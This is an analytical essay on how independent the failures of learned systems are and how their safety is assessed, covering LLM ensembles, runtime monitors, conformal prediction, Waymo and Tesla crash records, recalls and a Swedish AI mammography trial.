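*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in programs that 12 models wrote for 224 problems. The strongest models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, possibly because they avoided simple mistakes that the weaker ones shared. Failures still coincided far more often than they would by chance, especially on edge cases such as the largest permitted input. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88 to 91 percent, which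 was 44 percent of the gain possible if failures were independent. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24 percent of the possible gain.

For safety, the joint failure rate matters more than similarity. Suppose two older models are each wrong 10 percent of the time and both wrong 5 percent of the time, while two newer models are each wrong 1 percent of the time and both wrong 0.8 percent of the time. The newer pair is more correlated, because when one model fails, the other fails 80 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. Even so, both newer models fail together only about one-sixth as often as both older ones. Adding the second model halves the failure rate of the older system but cuts that of the newer one by only a fifth. More compute can therefore improve each model while making a second model less useful as a backup.

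A majority vote among models can be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting provides no way to tell which one.

Averaging numerical answers has a similar limit. If *n* forecasts have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ between them, averaging leaves this fraction of the error variance (the average squared size of the error, if the forecasts have no overall bias):

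ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ *n*

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging three models with a correlation of 0.77 leaves 85 percent of a single model's error variance, compared with 33 percent for three independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot reduce this below 77 percent.

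These studies tested language models, so their figures don't apply directly to the networks in a car, but the likely causes do. Two perception networks trained on one company's recordings have the same gaps in their data and the same labelling mistakes, even if their designs differ. A developer can run both on scenes held back from training and count how often they miss the same object. That count would be better evidence of whether the backup is useful than a different design or supplier.

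### A simple controller in reserve

Runtime assurance uses a backup that does a simpler job than the main component. A complex learned controller runs the system in normal conditions, while a monitor checks the actions it proposes. If an action would take the system too close to the edge of its safe region, the monitor switches control to a simple controller that engineers have checked thoroughly. It has to switch while the simple controller can still keep the system safe. Engineers then need to verify the monitor and the simple controller, but not the learned one.

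A rule for following another car shows how this works. Suppose a car travels at speed *v* behind another at speed *u*. If the driver ahead brakes as hard as possible, the car behind can stop in time if the gap is at least

safe gap = *vt* + *v*² ÷ 2*b* − *u*² ÷ 2*B*

where *t* is the delay before its brakes act, *b* is the braking it can guarantee, and *B* is the hardest braking the car ahead can manage. At 30 metres per second for both cars, with a delay of half a second, *b* at 6 metres per second squared and *B* at 8, the safe gap is about 34 metres. The monitor recalculates it many times a second and applies the brakes if the learned controller lets the gap shrink to that distance plus a small margin. However badly the learned controller judges distances, the car won't hit the one ahead while these assumptions hold.

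The assumptions can fail. If worn brakes provide only 5 metres per second squared, the car needs a gap of 49 metres, and with a gap of 34 metres it would hit the car ahead at about 12 metres per second. If the car ahead hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, the safe gap is 90 metres. A third car can also cut into a gap that was safe a moment earlier.

The most serious weakness is that the monitor may depend on the same perception as the controller it checks. Such a monitor can't calculate the gap to a car that the network hasn't detected. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which the tracking software drops a stopped car ahead after nine missed detections in a row, and five more lead to a crash. During those five, a monitor that relies on the tracker would treat the road as empty.

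Giving the monitor its own sensor reduces this dependence. Direct sunlight can blind a camera while a radar keeps measuring distance. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that redundancy may fail when a software fault freezes or delays the data before the system combines it, or when bad conditions coincide with a worn or misaligned sensor. Different sensors can also fail together on distant objects. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that these objects produce fewer laser returns and occupy fewer pixels in a camera image. The researchers ran a camera detector and a laser detector separately and sorted objects by whether both, one or neither found them. An engineer needs the size of the "neither" group to estimate how much protection a second sensor gives.

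A monitor also has to avoid raising too many false alarms. Suppose it checks ten decisions a second, and one decision in a million is dangerous. If it misses 1 percent of the dangerous decisions and wrongly rejects one safe decision in 100,000, it will intervene about 0.4 times an hour, and ten of every eleven interventions will be unnecessary. Sudden, unnecessary braking can itself cause a crash. Making the monitor less sensitive reduces false alarms but causes it to miss more real dangers.

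These errors are hard to measure because an intervention changes what happens next. As Salako and Muhammad explain, a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that the braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, usually in a simulation whose assumptions may be wrong.

Developers of AI agents sometimes use another language model to check an agent's work, but the two models may make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models overestimate the accuracy of weaker models because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given it themselves. In an experiment by Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a Llama model 67 percent. But the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had a reliable answer key, scoring 51 percent to the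 small Qwen model's 41 percent.

The fallback has to be safe. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. Stopping is usually safe for a train, but a car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash, and an airplane can't stop in flight. The flap controls of the Airbus A310 also compared two results and disconnected if they differed, since backup procedures allowed the airplane to land without those controls.

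### Uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs

A learned component can also reduce risk by reporting when its output is uncertain. The National Academies committee gives the example of a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down as it approaches, which may let the vision system recognise the object, and should leave a wide margin around the object if it could move.

The system can also withhold an answer when its confidence is low. Suppose a network classifies 10,000 images and gets 300 wrong, and most of the mistakes are among its least confident answers. Withholding those answers would avoid most of the mistakes.

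| Share of images it refuses | Images it answers | Mistakes left | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 300 | 3% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 90 | 1% |
| 30% | 7,000 | 35 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 25 | 0.5% |

Refusing the tenth of inputs with the lowest confidence scores cuts the error rate by two-thirds, but raising the share refused from 30 to 50 percent doesn't reduce it further, because the remaining mistakes have high confidence scores. The agents' confidence ratings in the GAIA tests by Rabanser and colleagues suggest that better models may still make such mistakes. Refusals also require help from another part of the system, about once a second for a camera network that processes ten frames a second and refuses a tenth of them.

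Conformal prediction turns a network's confidence into a guarantee. Instead of one answer, the system gives a set, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", and limits how often the set leaves out the truth. An engineer collects *n* labelled examples that the network didn't train on and gives each a score, for example 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the correct answer. The engineer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and, to allow a miss rate of α, uses the score in position

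(*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

as a limit. For each new image, the set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the limit.

With 999 examples and a miss rate of 1 percent, the limit is the 990th score. The guarantee requires the new image to be exchangeable with the examples, meaning that every order of the 1,000 images was equally likely. The new image's score is then equally likely to fall in any of 1,000 positions, so the set leaves out the truth at most 1 percent of the time. The guarantee holds even for a poor network, which produces larger sets.

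The guarantee is an average over all conditions. If a tenth of the images come from night driving, the sets could contain the right answer 99.9 percent of the time by day and only 90.9 percent at night, and still average 99 percent. If winter raises the share of night driving to half, the average drops to 95.4 percent, although the network hasn't changed. Engineers can set a separate limit for night driving, or update the limits as conditions change, but only if they have recent labelled examples.

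Conformal prediction also needs a lot of data to guarantee a very low miss rate. A guaranteed rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 examples. With fewer, the method can meet the guarantee only by returning a set that contains every possible answer, which a car can't use. Conformal prediction therefore has much the same limit as statistical testing.

Because conditions can change, the National Academies committee wants each learned component to have a detector for unfamiliar inputs. Such a detector compares the network's internal representation of an input with those of familiar inputs. But networks tend to learn only the features they need for their task. A network that distinguishes cars from lorries by their outline may not represent whether the wheels are on the ground, so the detector could classify an overturned lorry as familiar.

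Another approach is to train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. This fails when the networks make the same mistake, because they then agree on the wrong answer.

Engineers can test a detector on unusual objects that they kept out of the training data. If it flags 95 percent of them, that is useful evidence, but the test includes only objects that people had already thought of. The National Academies committee concludes that nobody can check before deployment whether these objects represent the surprises the system will encounter.

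### People as the backup

A person who takes over from a machine needs time to understand what is happening. Suppose a driver needs five seconds to look up, assess the road and start steering. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 150 metres in that time, while the braking system in the earlier example could stop it in 90 metres. The driver therefore can't be the backup for an obstacle that the car detects late. It is more realistic to plan the handover, for example as the car approaches the end of the freeway on which it can drive itself. Even then, the car must be able to stop safely if the driver doesn't respond.

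Supervision also becomes harder as the machine improves. Suppose a car needs rescuing once every 100 miles and its safety driver succeeds 99 percent of the time, which leaves one failure per 10,000 miles. A later version needs rescuing only once every 10,000 miles, or about every 333 hours at 30 miles an hour, but the driver has grown used to doing nothing and succeeds half the time. The car now needs rescuing one-hundredth as often, but the car and driver together fail once per 20,000 miles, which is only half as often as before. Doctors who check an AI system's readings of scans are similarly tempted to stop looking closely.

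People also do not fail fully independently of the systems they supervise. Fog and darkness make pedestrians harder for both drivers and cameras to see. Goel and colleagues cite a 2021 study that found early signs that image networks trained on more data make mistakes more like those of humans. If that trend continues, human supervisors will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

With remote helpers, nobody has to watch a car constantly, because it can stop and request advice, so a few people can support many cars. If each of 1,000 cars requests help once every two hours and each request takes a minute, about eight helpers are busy on average, and a staff of 15 could handle normal variation. Helpers can give wrong instructions, as has happened at Waymo. The arrangement also assumes that requests are mostly independent. If 300 cars request help at the same moment, the last will wait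 about 20 minutes.

The San Francisco power cut seems to have caused a failure of this kind at Waymo. A similar event could also disable the mobile network that connects the cars to their helpers. The operator can hire enough helpers to handle the worst such event it can foresee, but the cars still need a safe place to wait when they can't reach a helper.

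## The road record of driverless cars

Waymo's taxis have carried passengers in US cities with nobody at the wheel since 2020. Their crash record is the largest published body of evidence on how a safety-critical learned system performs in public use. The record depends on the sensors, fallbacks, remote helpers and behaviour of other drivers, as well as the learned software.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number it would expect if human drivers had covered the same distance in the same places.

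| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| An injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| An injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| An injury, involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |

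The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's rounded percentages and differences, so they may be off by one or two. All rows include crashes that other people caused, if something touched the Waymo car while it was in traffic.

### How Waymo builds its benchmark

Crashes per mile are hard to compare between driverless cars and human drivers because human drivers leave more crashes unreported. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required driverless-car companies to report their crashes, including many minor ones. For human drivers, NHTSA estimates that 60 percent of crashes with only property damage and 32 percent of crashes with injuries are not reported to the police. Waymo therefore concentrates on injuries and airbag deployments, which are harder to overlook than minor damage.

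The benchmark for human drivers starts with police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, covering only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. A driverless car that collides with another car after 100 miles has the same record as either driver, but would look twice as dangerous if compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles.

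Waymo then multiplies the human injury figure by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.32), or about 1.47, to allow for the unreported 32 percent. Without this step, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags, so those comparisons may slightly favour human drivers. It also gives more weight to the parts of each county where its cars drive most, because people crash more often in dense districts than in quiet ones.

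Human crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust the benchmark for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and older cars with fewer safety features. The age of the cars seems to explain little of the gap. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, found that Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90 percent fewer than recent human-driven models. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

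Waymo's totals combine every version of its software, which limits what they show about any one version. The company had 34 airbag crashes in its first 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million, and its later total implies about 46 in the next 200 million, or 0.23 per million. The human benchmark fell only from 1.65 to 1.61 over the same period, so easier streets are unlikely to explain the drop. But Waymo changed both its software and hardware as it expanded, and the public record isn't detailed enough to show how much larger models or more training compute contributed.

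### What three serious crashes can show

The table's data through March 2026 cover 220.6 million miles driven by Waymo. Over that distance, Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 50 expected for human drivers.

Three is a small number, and chance could easily have made it one or six. If a car's true rate would produce *m* such crashes on average over this distance, the probability of seeing three or fewer is

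e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m* + *m*² ÷ 2 + *m*³ ÷ 6)

The probability of seeing three or fewer crashes falls to 2.5 percent when *m*, the mean number of crashes, is 8.77. The probability of seeing three or more falls to 2.5 percent when *m* is 0.62. The 95 percent confidence interval is therefore 0.62 to 8.77 crashes, or 0.3 to 4.0 per 100 million miles. If the benchmark of 50 expected crashes is right, that is a reduction of between 82 and 99 percent.

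The table to June 2026 still implies three crashes, but the expected number is now 58, which raises the lower end of the range to 85 percent. The count could rise, because Waymo leaves a case out of this category until it obtains the police report. The results for individual cities need more caution. Waymo lists a reduction of 100 percent in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 serious crashes there, and cars no safer than human drivers would have a 15 percent chance of having none.

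If the cars averaged 20 miles per hour, including stops, they drove 220.6 million miles in about 11 million hours. Three crashes in that time give a rate of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, with an interval from 5.6 × 10⁻⁸ to 7.9 × 10⁻⁷. The human rate is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. At 15 miles per hour, all of these rates would be a quarter lower.

Waymo's serious-crash rate is within a factor of three of aviation's limit for hazardous failure conditions, 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. But that limit applies to each condition separately, while Waymo's rate covers crashes from all causes, including other people's driving.

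The imaginary car in the first section, whose network got 3 percent of frames wrong, created hazards about 20,000 times as often as Waymo's cars have serious crashes. Waymo's networks may be much better than that one, or the rest of the car and other road users may keep most hazards from becoming serious crashes. It isn't possible to tell from crash counts which explanation is right.

### The insurers' check

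The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), as a preprint in July 2026. To account for unreported crashes, Waymo scales up the human figures, but the IIHS researchers removed minor crashes from the driverless figures. They read the reports that companies had sent to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. Of the 736 crashes, 159 met that standard, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

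Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles in that period and had 1.28 such crashes per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 on the same types of road in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a confidence interval from 60 to 75 percent. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, based on 14 crashes. The severity of another seven was unknown, and if all of them caused injuries, the reduction would be about 72 percent.

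These results depend on the researchers' judgement about which crashes were minor. They started with 372 driverless Waymo crashes and excluded 308. If all 372 had counted, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. For the two rates to match, about 139 of the 308 would have to be crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. The reports mention police involvement in only 16 percent of the crashes that the researchers excluded across all companies. Adding back 16 percent of Waymo's excluded crashes would still leave its rate about 44 percent below the human one.

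In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but that result is based on two crashes. Waymo's own injury comparison, however, shows its largest reduction in San Francisco, at 90 percent. Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in the human benchmarks.

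| City | Human injury crashes per million miles, IIHS | Human injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Waymo's figure ÷ IIHS's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 1.5 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 1.4 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 2.3 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 5.3 |

The gap between the IIHS and Waymo benchmarks is about the size of Waymo's correction for unreported injuries in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but it is much larger in San Francisco. IIHS used an average for the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. That weighting makes sense for a taxi service that works mostly in busy districts, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on it. With IIHS's lower benchmark, Waymo's latest injury rate in San Francisco would still be 47 percent below that of human drivers, so the existence of a reduction is more certain than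 its size.

The benefit is smaller in crashes where a person fails to brake behind the driverless car, which a better driving model can only partly prevent. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, Waymo's cars ran into another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40 percent less often. Waymo's own figures have a similar pattern. By June 2026, its cars had been in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected, and in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected.

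Empty cars also account for some of the reduction in injuries. Nobody was inside the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes, and 81 percent of those 31 caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent of the crashes with people inside. Waymo points out, however, that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as crashes that caused injuries.

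Waymo told Claims Journal (2026) that the study confirmed its earlier finding of 79 percent fewer injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. The agreement is useful, but both studies rely on Waymo's crash reports and mileage figures, and they cover many of the same miles.

Other companies publish little or no mileage, so IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for them. One was Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The evidence of safety therefore comes from one company, Waymo, which chose to publish its mileage. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal data were not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

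### Deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison. The category of serious injury or worse includes deaths, so at most about three of the crashes to June 2026 were fatal, unless a police report is still missing. In December 2025, Wilkins wrote in *Waymo’s Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses* that the company had yet to cause a person's death. That statement doesn't rule out deaths in crashes that other drivers caused.

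Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes among the reports to the end of 2024, but Waymo had driven too few miles for this to reveal much about the true rate. Human drivers in their study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had an average of 1.1 fatal crashes in its 50 million miles, with a 33 percent chance of none.

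At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about six fatal crashes by June 2026. If all three of Waymo's most serious crashes were fatal, its rate would be half the human one, but a fleet with the human rate would still have a 15 percent chance of doing at least as well. If none were fatal, that chance would be one in 400. This comparison is rough because the mix of cities has changed since 2024.

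The cars have driven nearly 275 million miles, the distance that the zero-failure rule requires for a claim about deaths. But they used many versions of the software over that distance, and some of the three serious crashes may have been fatal.

Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This shows that the software avoids many of the mistakes that kill people today, such as speeding. But the sample contains only crashes that people had, so it can't be used to estimate how often the software would cause a fatal crash that a human driver would have avoided.

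### Tesla's count of zero

Tesla began driverless rides much later. Its safety report covers 3.11 million miles between 22 January and 18 October 2026, with no employee in the car. According to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé*, the report lists no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, and gives Tesla's estimates for human drivers over the same distance.

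The zero-failure rule applies here too. If human drivers would have had *E* events, an equally safe driverless car would have none with probability e^(−*E*). If the car does have none, the highest event rate consistent with that record is 3 ÷ *E* times the human rate.

| Event | Expected from human drivers | Chance of none at the human rate | Highest rate consistent with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with an injury | 9.1 | 1 in 9,000 | 33% of the human rate |
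| Crash with an airbag deployment | 4.1 | 1 in 60 | 73% of the human rate |
| Collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | 0.52 | 59% | 5.8 times the human rate |

Taken at face value, the record is good evidence that Tesla's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and moderate evidence that they have fewer airbag crashes. It provides almost no evidence about pedestrians and cyclists. It also provides almost none about serious injuries, because at Waymo's benchmark rate human drivers would have had only about 0.7 serious crashes over this distance.

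Tesla counts an injury only if its own car made the first contact. In one excluded case, a vehicle hit an SUV and pushed it into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and someone in the other vehicle went to hospital. Waymo's rules would count this crash. Including it would raise the highest plausible injury rate from 33 to 52 percent of the human rate.

The exclusion is a bigger problem if Tesla's estimate of 9.1 covers all injury crashes, regardless of which vehicle made first contact. The estimate works out to 2.9 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.25 that Waymo uses for Austin, where Tesla drove two-thirds of its miles. Waymo's figure covers all injury crashes, so Tesla's may too. Waymo's cars were the striking vehicle in only 11 of the 64 crashes that IIHS counted, so a rule like Tesla's could remove most of a carefully driven car's crashes from the record.

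The report also leaves out driving with a human monitor. In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs counted nine Tesla crashes in about 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, when an employee sat in the front passenger seat. Jacobs compared this with police-reported crashes among human drivers, which is unfair to Tesla because companies have to report many crashes that people wouldn't. A better comparison is with the 372 driverless Waymo crashes that IIHS considered before removing the minor ones. Waymo had one crash per 134,000 miles and Tesla had one per 55,000, although nine crashes are too few for a precise rate.

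TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* adds that the San Francisco Bay Area is missing because the law there still requires a safety driver. It also reports that NHTSA is looking into claims that Tesla's robotaxis exceeded speed limits near schools, without any collisions.

Tesla announced its first million driverless miles on 3 September, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone*, so about two-thirds of the total came in the following six and a half weeks. Only 113,000 miles were in rain. In December 2026 Tesla claimed more than 10 million autonomous miles, but UA.News' *Tesla robotaxis surpass 10 million autonomous miles* notes that this figure may include supervised rides and testing, so it can't simply be added to the driverless record.

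### Faults that came back

Waymo has had a series of systematic failures despite its low crash rates. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect has to file a recall, which for Waymo usually means updating the software on cars it owns.

| Recall | Problem | Cars | Known incidents at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | 19 in Austin, at least 6 in Atlanta |
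| April 2026 | Driving into flooded roads | 3,791 | 1 in San Antonio |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 in Arizona and California |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 |
| November 2026 | Losing track of a police officer's signal | 4,488 | 1 collision |

US law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing. In one of the Austin cases, a Waymo car drove past the bus while a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NHTSA thought earlier, unreported cases were likely, given how many miles the cars had driven.

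*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes recall documents that attribute the fault to a conflict between two intended behaviours: stopping for school buses and not holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After a car had stopped correctly, its software could treat it as being in the bus's way and drive on. The recall covered software releases from 20 August 2025 until a new release on 5 November, so an update may have introduced the problem. Waymo said that nobody had been hurt and that the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing the buses.

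Waymo finished updating its cars by 17 November 2025. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that they now performed better than human drivers around school buses, but gave no rate for either (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). Austin's school district recorded at least one more violation in the following weeks. It asked Waymo to suspend service around the start and end of the school day, but Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined.

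On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's update had fixed its cars' school bus safety violations. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents under review happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is limited evidence of improvement, because police don't see every violation and school buses run much less often during the summer holidays.

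The flooding case shows how a single fault can affect a whole fleet. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit slowed down for floodwater but drove into it. NHTSA estimated that all 3,791 cars had the same defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps the same day. Narrowing the operational domain this way was quick and sensible, but it doesn't improve the cars' ability to judge deep water.

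The construction-zone problem also returned in April and May 2026, when six Waymo cars in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco area drove into freeway construction zones. Waymo took its cars off freeways while it worked on a fix. According to the recall notice quoted in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, the software sometimes failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo said it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily and had itself reported the problem to regulators.

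By October Waymo's cars were back on freeways. They had eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. On 11 November California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. It filed the two latest recalls on 19 November. In The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo said that the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries and that it was still working on a remedy. It also repeated that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

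The other November recall followed a collision in May. An officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. Waymo finished updating its cars for this problem on 6 November.

School buses, roadworks, floods and police officers are all familiar parts of driving, and Waymo's recordings almost certainly contained most of them. Faults involving them are therefore weak evidence that the world keeps producing new kinds of rare situation, and more data and larger models might help. But Waymo attributes the school bus fault to how the system weighed two goals, and more examples of buses wouldn't necessarily have corrected that.

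### What each kind of evidence can decide

A driverless car can have a low average crash rate and still have a recurring defect, because most traffic violations don't end in a crash. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, according to Waymo (2026). At their current crash rate, they would have about 140 injury crashes a year, compared with almost 800 for human drivers over the same distance. Suppose the cars also passed 200 stopped school buses a year and hurt a child in one of every 1,000 cases. This would add one injury every five years, far too few to notice in the crash statistics.

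The freeway failures wouldn't appear in the comparison even if they caused injuries, because the benchmark covers only surface streets. Waymo considers its freeway mileage too low for a statistical comparison with human drivers and plans to publish one later. The surface-street record can't substitute for that comparison, because vehicles travel much faster on freeways and a mistake there is more likely to kill.

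The average crash rate is the right evidence for deciding whether driverless taxis should replace human drivers on a city's streets, because a lower rate means fewer people are hit, whatever causes the remaining crashes. For a city council or an insurer, a reduction of between half and nine-tenths in injury crashes is a strong argument for allowing the taxis.

When a defect recurs, the narrower decision is whether to let the cars keep driving in the conditions that trigger it before the fix is shown to work. The alternative is usually to restrict where or when the cars drive, rather than to use human drivers. For example, a car that avoids freeways until it can recognise a closed lane keeps its advantage over human drivers on other roads.

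Waymo's refusal to suspend service around school hours in Austin is harder to judge, because human drivers might have made those trips instead. By Waymo's figures, its cars have about 0.32 fewer crashes that injure pedestrians per million miles than human drivers do. If the defect led to five illegal passes per million miles, suspending the service would reduce pedestrian injuries only if more than one pass in 16 hurt someone. That is a reasonable case against a complete suspension, but a weaker one against routing the cars away from school bus stops at those times, which would have kept most of the service running.

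Waymo could check whether the fix worked by counting how many stopped school buses its cars have met since the update and how many they passed. By the zero-failure rule, about 30,000 encounters without a violation would show that the cars pass fewer than one stopped bus in 10,000. Violations have continued since the update, so the count of encounters without a violation would have to start again after the latest fix.

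## Trials and recalls of medical AI

The size of Waymo's safety benefit depends on whose estimate of human crash rates is right. Medical researchers can avoid such disputes with a randomised trial, which assigns patients by chance to care with or without an AI system. In a large trial, the two groups will be alike in age, health and things nobody recorded. If their results differ by more than chance can explain, the AI is the cause. A taxi company could randomly assign ride requests to human drivers and driverless cars, but serious crashes are so rare that it would need tens of millions of miles in each group to compare their crash rates.

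A randomised trial also measures the combined effect of a model and the doctors who use it, whereas accuracy tests leave out what doctors do with the model's output. Suppose 100 women have breast cancer and a radiologist working alone would find 75 of the cancers. The software marks ten of the other 25, but the radiologist dismisses six of those marks. The radiologist also looks less carefully at images without marks and misses three cancers that would otherwise have been easy to find. Although the software detected ten cancers that the radiologist would have missed, only one more woman is diagnosed.

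### Breast screening in Sweden

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. With AI, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The program also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. After 19 exclusions, the AI group had 53,043 women and the other group had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

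The AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent and increased the number of cancers found at screening by 29 percent, according to an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The other results in this table come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

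| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion*.

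Interval cancers are those that screening does not find but doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept the AI if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 percent in these cancers. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase, so the AI narrowly met this criterion. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates the result by describing it as a 12 percent reduction. If the AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 41 percent of the time. A trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80 percent chance of confirming a true reduction of 12 percent.

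Some of the increase in sensitivity may not have benefited patients. Judging by the rates, screening with AI found about 75 more cancers but was followed by only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have come to light within two years. Some would have grown and become harder to treat, but others might never have caused harm, in which case the AI led to unnecessary treatment. The European panel favours early detection as the explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but a slow-growing cancer that would never have caused harm can look the same. The next round of screening could help settle this, since the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find if the AI found them early.

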